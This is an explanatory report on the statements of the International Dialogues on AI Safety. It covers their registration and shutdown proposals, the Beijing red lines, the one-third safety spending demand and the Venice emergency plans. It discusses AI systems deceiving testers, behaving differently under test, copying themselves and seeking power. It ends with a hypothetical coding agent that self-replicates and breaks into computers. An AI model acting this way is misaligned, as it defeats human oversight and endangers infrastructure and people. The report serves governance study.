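# Research and Governance Priorities in the Statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–2025

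## What the International Dialogues on AI Safety are

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which senior scientists from China and Western countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and sign a common statement. Five took place between October 2023 and April 2026, at Ditchley Park near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Most participants are computer scientists; others work on law, public policy or international relations. They do not negotiate for their governments, and their statements are recommendations without legal force.

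The signatories address governments, AI companies and other researchers. Some of their requests are for joint work, meaning research or institutions that people from several states would run together. Others are for parallel duties, which each state would perform at home, perhaps to a common standard. At Ditchley, for example, the signatories asked for a global network of safety research institutions, which several countries would have to build, and also asked governments to make developers register their most capable models, which leaves each country in charge of its own developers.

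### Three terms in the statements

Most of the requests concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The models the scientists had in mind at Ditchley in 2023 are no longer frontier models because newer systems have surpassed them.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In misuse, the system does what a person wants, and that person wants to do harm. The signatories of IDAIS's Beijing text, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), name both as sources of catastrophic risk and expect both to grow as machines approach human intelligence. The remedies differ, since checking users' identities may keep a terrorist away from a model but does not stop a model from copying itself without permission.

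A global public good is a benefit open to all countries that no country can secure alone, such as the control of infectious disease. The signatories have called AI safety a global public good since Ditchley, where they concluded that public and private money should fund safety research and that researchers should share their advances widely. In the Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they argue that protection against AI risks has to be global because the risks are global. They ask states to treat safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

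That separation is difficult because a researcher who explains how to make a powerful system safe may also reveal how to make it powerful. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such meetings, warns that technical insights could leak to a rival, speed up development generally, or give know-how to someone reckless. Institutions that fear a leak may also refuse to let their people attend. The guide recommends discussing concepts rather than technical specifics, which limits the risk but also limits how much practical research participants can do at a dialogue.

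### Founders and organisers

Four scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI systems that could be proven beneficial. Ya-Qin Zhang was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before becoming founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. All four attended the meetings in Venice in 2024 and London in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, who has also won the Turing Award, has taken part since the Beijing meeting.

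FAR.AI, a non-profit for research on trustworthy AI, organised and facilitated the Ditchley meeting with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, as its staff wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that event and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted every meeting since. Heide had studied Chinese AI progress and policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta, according to their FAR.AI profiles (*Fynn Heide* and *Conor McGurk*).

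The Forum started as a project under FAR.AI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives and manages money for a group without charitable status. It is now a separate American non-profit. FAR.AI dates the separation to the second half of 2024 in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, but announced its completion on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. Both dates can be right, because the Forum obtained its own tax status before taking over its activities. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

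Guest and colleagues advise organisers to seek non-partisan funding so that neither Washington nor Beijing can regard the talks as the other's project. The Forum reports that it takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories. One known funder, the Packard Foundation, is American. Its grants list entry *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* shows $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months.

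An "unofficial" dialogue in China can have a host with close ties to the state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the second meeting, is a quasi-government organisation according to Guest and colleagues. The central government and the city of Beijing fund it, and it was also among the leading developers of frontier models when they wrote in 2023.

### The five meetings

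| Meeting | Place | Dates | Hosts | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley (IDAIS-Oxford) | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023; statement released 31 October | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | Aman Summer Palace | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Red lines: things no AI system should be able to do or should ever do |
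| Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Safety as a global public good; preparing for emergencies |
| Shanghai | Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI deception and human control |
| London | Royal Society | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

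Published dates for the meetings sometimes differ. FAR.AI's list of past events dates the Ditchley meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is the date of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which places the meeting "earlier this month". FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6–8 September, while the organisers give 5 September as the first day.

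The Ditchley release was timed for the eve of the first AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) describes the summit as a gathering of governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. The scientists wanted to inform official processes of this kind, but could do so only from outside. The same is true of the United Nations' similarly named Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN members could take part there as states, and officials spoke on their behalf. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is one such speech.

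### How a meeting runs

The Beijing meeting is the clearest example of how the dialogues usually run. On the first day the scientists presented their AI safety research agendas to one another, discussed possible systems of regulation and agreed on a statement. On the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported afterwards, in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It did not name them or mention any promises, so the remark is evidence of little beyond access and a polite reception. Somebody probably brought a draft of the statement, since a group is unlikely to write a page and a half of policy from nothing in one day, but FAR.AI did not describe how it was written.

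The Venice meeting followed the same order over three days. The sessions covered warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the new government AI safety institutes, verification (ways for one party to check another's claims about an AI system) and international institutions. The scientists drafted a text from these discussions and presented it to a group of policymakers including Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland. In Shanghai, they again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives after the technical discussions. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days of discussion, drafting and signing, with no separate session for officials.

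The texts were drafted before the presentation, so the officials and executives heard a finished proposal. Their presence in the programme does not mean that they agreed to it or helped to write it.

### What a Track II dialogue can and cannot do

Diplomats call talks of this kind Track II. The participants come from different states and often have good contacts in their governments, but they have no mandate to negotiate. Track I is the official channel. Heide wrote the guide with Guest and Aird in the same month he attended the Ditchley meeting, so it is a fair indication of what the organisers hoped for, although it concerns safety dialogues in general.

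Guest and colleagues expect two main benefits. Participants may understand the risks better and share that understanding with the institutions where they have influence, and the meetings may prepare the ground for official cooperation. Their reasoning is that a company or government may skip an expensive precaution because it assumes its rival will skip it too, and that this assumption is harder to hold when experts from both countries publicly say they share a concern. This is why the guide suggests publishing a summary after a dialogue, while recommending that the discussion itself follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. IDAIS goes further than a summary, since its participants sign an agreed text.

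People usually cite the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957 onwards to discuss nuclear weapons, as the precedent for IDAIS. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the magazine editor Nathan Gardels credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other agreements, and regards IDAIS as a similar effort. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because governments negotiated those treaties for their own reasons and Gardels does not try to separate the scientists' influence from theirs. He also co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting.

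A Track II dialogue cannot commit anyone. No state has signed an IDAIS statement as a state, and none of the statements sets up a body with the power to enforce it. The signatories only give advice, using verbs such as "recommend", "call on" and "encourage". At Venice they wrote that the international community "should consider" setting up the processes they proposed. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, labels the Beijing and Venice statements as "enacted" and attaches a date, which can mislead readers. No parliament or government enacted either statement, and the label in that archive covers texts that an international initiative has issued.

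A signature also does not bind the signatory's employer. Guest and colleagues ask organisers to make sure participants know the limits of each other's influence, because trust will suffer if a participant's organisation later acts against the views the participant expressed in the meeting.

People probably sign in a personal capacity, but this is an inference rather than a rule that IDAIS has published. Participants in Track II talks generally speak for themselves, as the same guide explains, and nobody has claimed to sign for an institution. Neither the Ditchley text nor the London text contains a clause on the point, and the lists of names give mixed evidence. The Center for Human-Compatible AI printed the posts of 18 of the 19 Ditchley signatories but left the line blank for Karine Perset, who works on AI policy at the intergovernmental OECD. That would make sense if she signed as an individual,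 though the centre gave no reason. At Venice, however, one signatory was a senior official of Singapore's media and technology authority.

Taking part in a personal capacity also means something different for the two main groups. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than their American counterparts. Those ties may restrict what they can say, and may lead others to take a private remark as an official position. Pugwash had the same imbalance with its Soviet members. The imbalance is also useful to readers of a joint statement. If participants who had to consider their government's reaction accepted a proposal, the government may at least find it tolerable. That is a guess, and no substitute for an official endorsement.

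Such dialogues also carry risks for those who attend. Critics at home may accuse them of dealing with an adversary, and officials may resent what looks like private foreign policy. Either reaction would weaken the people who care most about safety. The guide therefore recommends inviting participants from third countries and meeting on fairly neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has included Canadian, British and Singaporean participants, among others. It has held three meetings in Europe and two in China, but none in Singapore, Switzerland or the United States.

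There is little evidence so far that the statements have influenced policy. Zhang, a founder of the series, said after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference for policies and regulations, but he gave no example. A smaller claim, and one that is easier to check, is that a World Economic Forum article (2025) on behavioural red lines for AI points to the Beijing statement as an earlier treatment of a similar idea.

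### Where to read the texts

The Safe AI Forum keeps the statements on the IDAIS website, and those are the versions to trust when copies differ. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release also includes the full Ditchley text in English and Chinese. AGORA has English copies of the Beijing and Venice statements, but its editors warn that these are unofficial and may lack footnotes. The Shanghai text is on the IDAIS website in English and Chinese. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full London text with the official Chinese translation.

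Copies of the Venice text need particular care. Gardels reprinted its three recommendations in 2024 and said he gave them in full, but his wording differs from the archived text in several places. In his version, the proposed research funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development, whereas in the IDAIS text that AGORA holds, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of it.

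## The Ditchley and Beijing texts: safety funding, registration and red lines

The one-third share in Gardels's version of the Venice text dates from Ditchley, where the signatories asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development (R&D) on safety. The Beijing signatories repeated this demand, though their meeting is better known for its red lines. The Ditchley signatories had already called for red lines, with a harsher penalty than anyone proposed in Beijing, and the Beijing signatories added a list of them.

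### What the Ditchley signatories asked of governments

Most of the Ditchley proposals concern domestic regulation. Governments would require anyone who created, sold or used a model above a capability threshold to register it, because they could not otherwise see risks emerging. The requirement would also cover open-source copies, which anyone can download, and modified versions made by others.

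There was good reason to include modified versions, because someone could turn a registered, well-behaved model into an unregistered, dangerous one in an afternoon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue from that autumn, describes an experiment by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They fine-tuned open models on only 100 malicious examples, using one hour of GPU time. The models then produced harmful content while remaining largely useful for ordinary tasks. However, a duty this broad would also apply to a small company that adapts a powerful open model for customer service, and the signatories did not set the threshold or propose exemptions.

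Concordia AI points out that China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, although these rules did not focus on frontier AI safety. For Chinese officials, the proposal would have meant extending an existing system.

Registration works only if developers come forward. Perhaps for this reason, the Ditchley signatories also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, where developers train their biggest models, and to track AI incidents. They did not specify how large a data centre must be to require monitoring or what counts as an incident.

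Frontier developers would also have to undergo independent third-party audits of their information security and model safety. They would give the authorities their risk assessments, risk-management policies and predictions of how a system would behave in outside tests and after release. The predictions are the most original item on this list. If a developer predicts that its model will refuse certain requests and the model complies, the regulator learns that the developer does not fully understand its system, even if nobody has come to harm.

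By 2026 companies were doing some of this voluntarily. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies, five of which also answered a questionnaire. Several had published safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, but these sometimes lacked independent audits. OpenAI answered that it had no written policy of notifying an outside body when a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said that it aimed to share such information with governments where appropriate. The grades, unlike the companies' answers, come from people close to the dialogues, since the institute's president, Max Tegmark, signed the Ditchley statement, and three of the graders (Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng) have signed IDAIS statements.

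The toughest Ditchley proposal would require operators to immediately terminate any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. Governments would cooperate to build and maintain rapid and safe shutdown procedures for this. The signatories did not specify any red lines.

A requirement to shut down "every copy" of a model is hard to meet. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that was too flattering towards users. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested its ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within twelve hours. Neither method works on files that other people have already downloaded. A shutdown rule can therefore do little once an open model is released, and safety depends almost entirely on checks before release.

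The signatories wanted developers to be required to satisfy regulators that a system would not cross the red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. Yoshua Bengio and Russell went further in their own remarks, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published with the text. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before training, and Russell said that those who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Under the agreed text, a developer could start training and produce its evidence along the way.

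The word "deployment" is also ambiguous, because companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. OpenAI reported in the 2026 survey that outside testers finished only after its staff had broad access. A regulator who counted only public release as deployment would have accepted this order, but one worried about loss of control might not have.

### The five red lines

Five months after Ditchley, the signatories in Beijing listed the red lines that the earlier statement had left unspecified. They called the list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later dialogues.

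| Red line | What the text rules out | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Being able to copy or improve itself, or to create a system of similar or greater ability, without human approval and assistance | "explicit" |
| Power seeking | Taking actions to increase its own power and influence | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
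| Cyberattacks | Being able to carry out cyberattacks that cause financial losses or equivalent harm | "autonomously", "serious" |
| Deception | Being able to mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other four lines | "consistently" |

The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the scientists want to prohibit systems that can "seek power or deceive their creators". It omits the word "consistently", without which the prohibition would cover any chatbot that has ever misled an engineer about itself. Much of the debate about whether the red lines are reasonable depends on such qualifying words.

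The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, so a system that could copy itself would cross the line even if it had never done so. The line on power seeking prohibits conduct. The weapons line concerns a system's effect on people, and it is the only one of the five that deals purely with human misuse. Testers can look for an ability in a laboratory before release, but to measure an effect on people, they have to compare people who have the system with people who do not.

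Under the replication line, the word "explicit" means that an operator who gives an AI agent free use of a server has not thereby approved copying. The line does not specify whether approval must come from a user, the developer or a regulator, and one general permission might cover a thousand copies. It also requires human assistance as well as approval. Read literally, a system that had permission but needed no help would cross the line, so a person would have to take part in every act of copying or improvement. It is unclear how much that person must do. An engineer who presses a button to approve code that a model has written for its successor has arguably assisted, but few people would say the engineer controlled the process.

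"Unduly" assumes some standard of due influence, but the signatories did not give one. A trading program increases its influence whenever it makes money, as its owner intended, and an agent that requests extra access rights to finish a task also gains a little power. Somebody has to decide whether the test is the law, the owner's instructions or how much the system acquires. The word "its" also limits the line to the system's own power, so an obedient system that made its owner enormously powerful would not cross it. At Ditchley, the signatories had warned of something close to this, writing that even aligned AI systems could destabilise or disempower existing institutions.

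To judge whether a system "substantially" helps people design weapons, a regulator needs a baseline. Suppose that 5 in 100 volunteers complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task with ordinary internet access, and 10 in 100 complete it with a model's help. The success rate has doubled, or risen by five percentage points, and a regulator could reach a different verdict depending on which measure it used. The result also depends on who the volunteers are. A model may help beginners far more than experts, yet a small gain for an expert who already has a laboratory may be more dangerous. The word "design" is also narrow. The reference to the biological and chemical weapons conventions widens the red line for those weapons, because the conventions also ban production and stockpiling. For nuclear weapons, only help with design would count.

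The cyberattack red line covers "serious" losses, but a sum that would ruin a small firm might be trivial to a bank. Testers can observe whether a system breaks into a practice network, but not how much money a real victim would have lost. Because the line applies to attacks that a system carries out autonomously, it leaves out a criminal who uses AI at every step but makes the decisions himself. That kind of misuse became a main subject in London two years later.

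Deception is the most narrowly defined of the five red lines. The definition excludes lies to users or the public, and lies about anything except the other four lines. "Consistently" implies a rate, but the signatories did not set one. A system that fools its testers one time in ten hardly does so consistently, yet a single success is enough if the regulator tests only once. Even with a more precise word, the better a system is at misleading its testers, the less likely they are to find out. They can partly work around this by building a hidden fault into a model and checking whether their usual tests reveal it.

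Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed the text, said afterwards that there had been "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). The qualifying words in the red lines may have made agreement easier, because two people can both oppose undue influence while disagreeing about what counts as undue. This is a guess, since IDAIS has not published the drafts or the discussion. The words may also have been included because the lines would otherwise have forbidden ordinary software.

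### How the Beijing signatories wanted to enforce the lines

The enforcement plan starts with registration, which states should introduce "immediately". Unlike in the Ditchley version, developers would register training runs as well as models, and the threshold could depend on computing power as well as capability. Computing power is easier to use because a developer knows roughly how much it will need before training starts, but can't fully know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. However, a threshold for single runs would miss most of a company's experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, found that final training runs make up only a small share of spending on R&D computing at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

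Under the Beijing text, registration would also give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". This is weaker than the Ditchley text's call for immediate termination of any system that crosses a red line, including all its copies, although the Ditchley text does not list the red lines. The Beijing text lists them but does not call for termination. It also omits data-centre monitoring, incident tracking and third-party audits of developers, all of which are in the Ditchley text.

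The Beijing signatories relied on trade instead of termination. Domestic regulators would adopt requirements that matched a global standard, and countries whose regulations failed an international audit against it would lose access to global markets. If a country let its developers release systems without checking them against the red lines, the penalty would fall on all its AI companies, including careful ones, giving them a reason to press their government for better rules.

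The signatories claimed that this would effectively prevent the development and deployment of systems that breach the lines. That is too optimistic, because losing export markets hurts a company that sells abroad but does little to an army, a company that serves only its home market, or a developer that releases its model as a free download. The penalty also works only if other states are willing to enforce it. If the United States or China failed the audit, the remaining countries would have to shut out companies whose products many of their own firms use. The signatories at Venice still kept loss of market access as a possible penalty in IDAIS's next statement.

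The plan also puts the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", which they could do with rigorous empirical tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The Ditchley statement had required developers to satisfy regulators, whereas the Beijing sentence does not name anyone who has to be convinced. When the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the Beijing rule would still require the developer to delay release, whereas a rule that made regulators prove danger would let the release go ahead.

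Tests in which a system never copies itself can only put an upper limit on how often it would. If the true rate of copying is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials that give the system a chance to copy itself is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 trials without copying, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At a million uses a day, that would still allow up to about 3,000 incidents a day. The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system does not behave differently when it is under test.

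Proofs would avoid this weakness, but a mathematician can only prove a statement written in mathematical terms. It may be possible to write such a statement about copying files, because a program either copies certain files or does not. "Unduly increase its power" would be much harder to formalise. Proofs, the strongest kind of evidence on the signatories' list, therefore suit the red lines that are already the most precise.

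### One third of what?

At Ditchley, the signatories called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI R&D on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". In Beijing, they asked both developers and government funders to invest at least a third of their AI R&D budgets in safety. They dropped the references to governance research and to academic and non-profit recipients, perhaps only to save space.

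The one-third figure was already in circulation. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", an article by 24 experts from the same autumn as the Ditchley meeting, recommends that major technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethics, according to Concordia AI. Its authors included two of the Ditchley convenors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. An expert paper on AI risks that the University of Oxford (2024) publicised the following May included Russell, Zhang, Gillian Hadfield, Dawn Song and Xue Lan among its authors, all of whom had signed the Ditchley or Beijing statement. Because of this overlap, the repeated figure is weak evidence that separate groups of experts arrived at it independently. Neither IDAIS text contains a calculation supporting a third rather than a fifth or a half, and the figure is probably best read as "far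 more than now".

The demand that at least one third of AI R&D spending go to safety would require a developer to spend at least one dollar on safety for every two dollars on other AI R&D.

An imaginary company has an AI R&D budget of $1 billion. It spends $40 million on long-term safety research, such as studying how models work inside and testing them for dangerous capabilities. It spends another $80 million on filters and on defences against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's restrictions. Training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests costs $120 million, and protecting it from theft costs $60 million. The budget also includes $100 million for the final training run of the company's main model, which the accountants might classify as production rather than research.

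| What the company counts as safety | Amount | Share of the full $1 billion | Share if the final training run is not R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term safety research only | $40 million | 4% | 4.4% |
| Also filters and jailbreak defences | $120 million | 12% | 13.3% |
| Also training to follow instructions and refuse harm | $240 million | 24% | 26.7% |
| Also protection against theft | $300 million | 30% | 33.3% |

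The company's safety spending is either 4 per cent or exactly a third of its budget, depending on what counts as safety. On the narrowest count, reaching a third without cutting other work would mean raising safety spending from $40 million to $480 million, which would increase the whole budget by 44 per cent. If the company kept its budget at $1 billion, it would have to cut its other work by about 30 per cent.

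It is unclear which count the signatories intended. At Ditchley they wrote that advanced systems must be aligned with their designers' intent and with appropriate norms and values, robust against malicious actors and rare failures, and under sufficient human control. Filters and training in following instructions fit that description fairly well, but protection against theft does not, since the signatories dealt with information security separately, under audits. This reading would put the imaginary company at 24 per cent. But they also wrote of "immense research progress", which suggests solving new problems rather than maintaining a filter. The Future of Life Institute separates the two in its questionnaire, where immediate product safety includes filters, jailbreak prevention and training on human feedback, and forward-looking research includes the study of how models work internally.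 A serious spending commitment would have to use one of these definitions or set a share for each.

Nobody has decided whether a foundation's grants should also count towards the third that a developer is asked to spend on safety. The foundation that controls a large stake in OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion within a year. One core area is "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research. In its survey answers, OpenAI described this work as part of its approach to safety, but did not give the share that would go to research of the kind the IDAIS signatories wanted.

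No reliable estimate exists of what developers spend on safety. In 2026 the institute asked companies how many technical staff worked in each safety team. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts. Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the Beijing text, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Ten or so people are unlikely to amount to a third of a leading developer's research effort, although the answer covers only one team and excludes its computing costs.

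Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the safety share of AI companies' research from outside. It used a language model to sort 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, while the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. Finke doubted that this measured what he wanted to know, since it counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project. A reader also pointed out that he had missed many safety posts that Anthropic publishes on a separate site. Another commenter raised the more basic objection that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Counts of publications will therefore tend to overstate the safety share.

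Headcounts suggest that the share is far below a third, at least on a narrow definition of AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called investment in safety roles something like a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful, and suggested that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She described her estimate as rough, and it is not precise enough to show whether the true share is 2 per cent or 10. There does not seem to be even a rough comparable figure for governments, partly because it is unclear whether a public grant for, say, reliable medical software counts as AI safety.

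### Are the red lines too vague to enforce?

One objection to the Beijing list is that nobody could enforce it as written. A regulator who shut down a system for "unduly" increasing its influence would have to defend that word in court, where the developer would have a good case. Later efforts have not filled this gap, which has strengthened the objection. A public appeal to governments in September 2025, with 200 prominent initial signatories, suggested some red lines but did not specify which ones to set, according to Wikipedia's article *Global call for AI red lines*. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers a closed session that experts held in London that December on how to define unacceptable risks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that companies' published safety frameworks also sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and they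 urged even Anthropic, which had the highest grade, to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones.

The Beijing signatories anticipated that the red lines would need to be turned into tests. They wrote that "we" should develop methods for doing so before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing the lines. They also called for investment in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and in automated testing under human oversight, so that tests could keep up with the technology. On this view, the five lines are headings for a technical standard that others would write, and it is unfair to criticise the statement for lacking a standard's detail.

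This reply has some merit, since regulators do turn vague prohibitions into tests. A Chinese example was available at the time. In October 2023 a national standards committee published a draft on the security of generative AI services, which Concordia AI summarised. One of its categories was content that violates socialist core values, a phrase at least as open to interpretation as "undue influence". The draft made it workable by having reviewers put 1,000 test questions to a model and requiring at least 90 per cent of the answers to pass. Reviewers could still argue about a single answer, but a company would know what test it had to pass.

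The same example shows why red lines are harder to test. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive content, but a system that helped with a biological weapon in 10 per cent of attempts would plainly have crossed the line. A test for a red line has to detect rare events, and finding none is weak evidence that they won't happen.

The Beijing plan puts the burden of proof on developers, so they cannot benefit from an unclear rule simply by pointing out that it is unclear. A cautious regulator could refuse approval until the developer proposed a convincing meaning for "substantially" and met it, but a lenient one could accept almost anything. Because each country would have its own regulator, Chinese and American officials might enforce the same sentence quite differently, which would defeat the purpose of red lines that the signatories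 had described as an international coordination mechanism. The global standards and the international audit were supposed to prevent this, but nobody has written the standard that auditors would need to compare the two countries' rules.

The reply is weakest on timing. The signatories set a deadline, but they defined it by another unmeasured quantity, "meaningful risk", and did not assign the work to any institution. At Venice, six months later, they proposed early-warning thresholds and international funds for verification research, which would have filled some of these gaps. Experiments and incidents since then have made it doubtful that the tests will be ready before the first system that needs them.

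## The Venice text: emergency preparedness, safety assurance and independent research

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the statement from the Venice meeting held six months after Beijing, concentrates on enforcing the red lines. It proposes three processes for states to set up in parallel. Emergency preparedness agreements would bring national safety authorities together before an accident happened. A safety assurance framework would require developers to show that their most capable models are safe. Independent research, with money from new global funds, would give states ways to check the claims of developers and other states.

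The signatories had already asked for registration at both earlier meetings, and the threat of lost market access came from the Beijing statement. Contingency plans, early-warning thresholds, safety cases and the funds were new. The Venice text was also the first to try to connect these measures, since an authority cannot plan for an accident with a model it does not know about, and a developer's evidence is of little use if nobody can check it.

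### Safety as a separate area of cooperation

The Venice statement asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", which did not require them to stop competing. Chinese and American researchers could develop a test for dangerous behaviour together, or work on the same grant, while their governments kept competing to build better models.

The Venice statement cites two summits of governments as proof that such cooperation was possible, along with the AI safety institutes that states founded as a result, which are public bodies that test AI systems and do safety research. The proof is weaker than it looks, because much of this cooperation was between friendly states and left China out. The text that leaders adopted at the second summit, in Seoul, affirms the importance of working together on the science of AI safety (Prime Minister of Canada,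 2024). It carries the names of ten countries and the European Union, but not China. Two months after Venice, safety institutes and similar offices met in San Francisco to start an international network. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) listed ten members, again without China.

By 2026 the prospects had not obviously improved. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an intergovernmental meeting for which the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments ranked capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI, first. The American official who spoke at the meeting emphasised adoption and economic growth.

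A separate area for safety also suits research much better than restraint. Researchers can share a test method without revealing much about their own side's best models, but some of the Venice proposals would oblige states to do more. A state that declares a large training run tells its rivals roughly how far it has got. Caution also slows development. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, late in 2026, that it had paused training of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. The signatories seem to have recognised this difficulty, since they limited their request to academic and technical activity, but their preparedness agreements would need governments to cooperate on much more.

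### Preparing for an emergency

The signatories wanted states to agree on preparations for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale". Such preparations are worth having whether the systems arrive in two years or thirty, so people who disagree about timing can support the same plan.

Each state would first create domestic authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents. The word "authorities" can mean agencies or legal powers, and a country would need both, because staff who understand a report can do little if they cannot order a company to act. Developers would register their models with the authority and disclose information about them, but the signatories did not specify what information.

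Safety authorities and experts would then set up incident reporting and agree on tripwires. A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that triggers a required response. The signatories used the word without defining it or giving an example. To be useful, a tripwire needs a measurable condition, a person or system to measure it, and a response that everyone knows beforehand. It also needs a rule for doubtful cases, which are likely to be the most common.

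The national authorities would jointly write a global contingency plan for severe incidents. An international body would coordinate them and ensure that every state adopted minimum standards for registration, disclosure and tripwires. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' web page, calls this "a set of global authorities and agreements", which is a little misleading because the authorities would be national and the only global institution would be a coordinating body with no stated power to punish anyone. States would have to put pressure on one another, for instance by closing their markets. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime that could prevent the development of models posing a global catastrophic risk.

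A hypothetical incident shows what each piece is for. Suppose a Canadian company has registered a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. A copy of the agent gets onto rented servers in Singapore and starts breaking into other computers to get more processing power. One break-in stops the cranes at a port in Brazil.

The company notices unfamiliar traffic at two in the morning. Under an agreed tripwire, it must halt the model everywhere and inform the Canadian authority within an hour if there is any sign of a copy running on machines outside its control, even if it does not yet know what happened. The authority looks up the registration to find out what the model can do and who has its files, then sends a report to its counterparts abroad. An official in Brasília, who has already received a report of a strange computer failure at a port, now sees that the two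 reports are connected.

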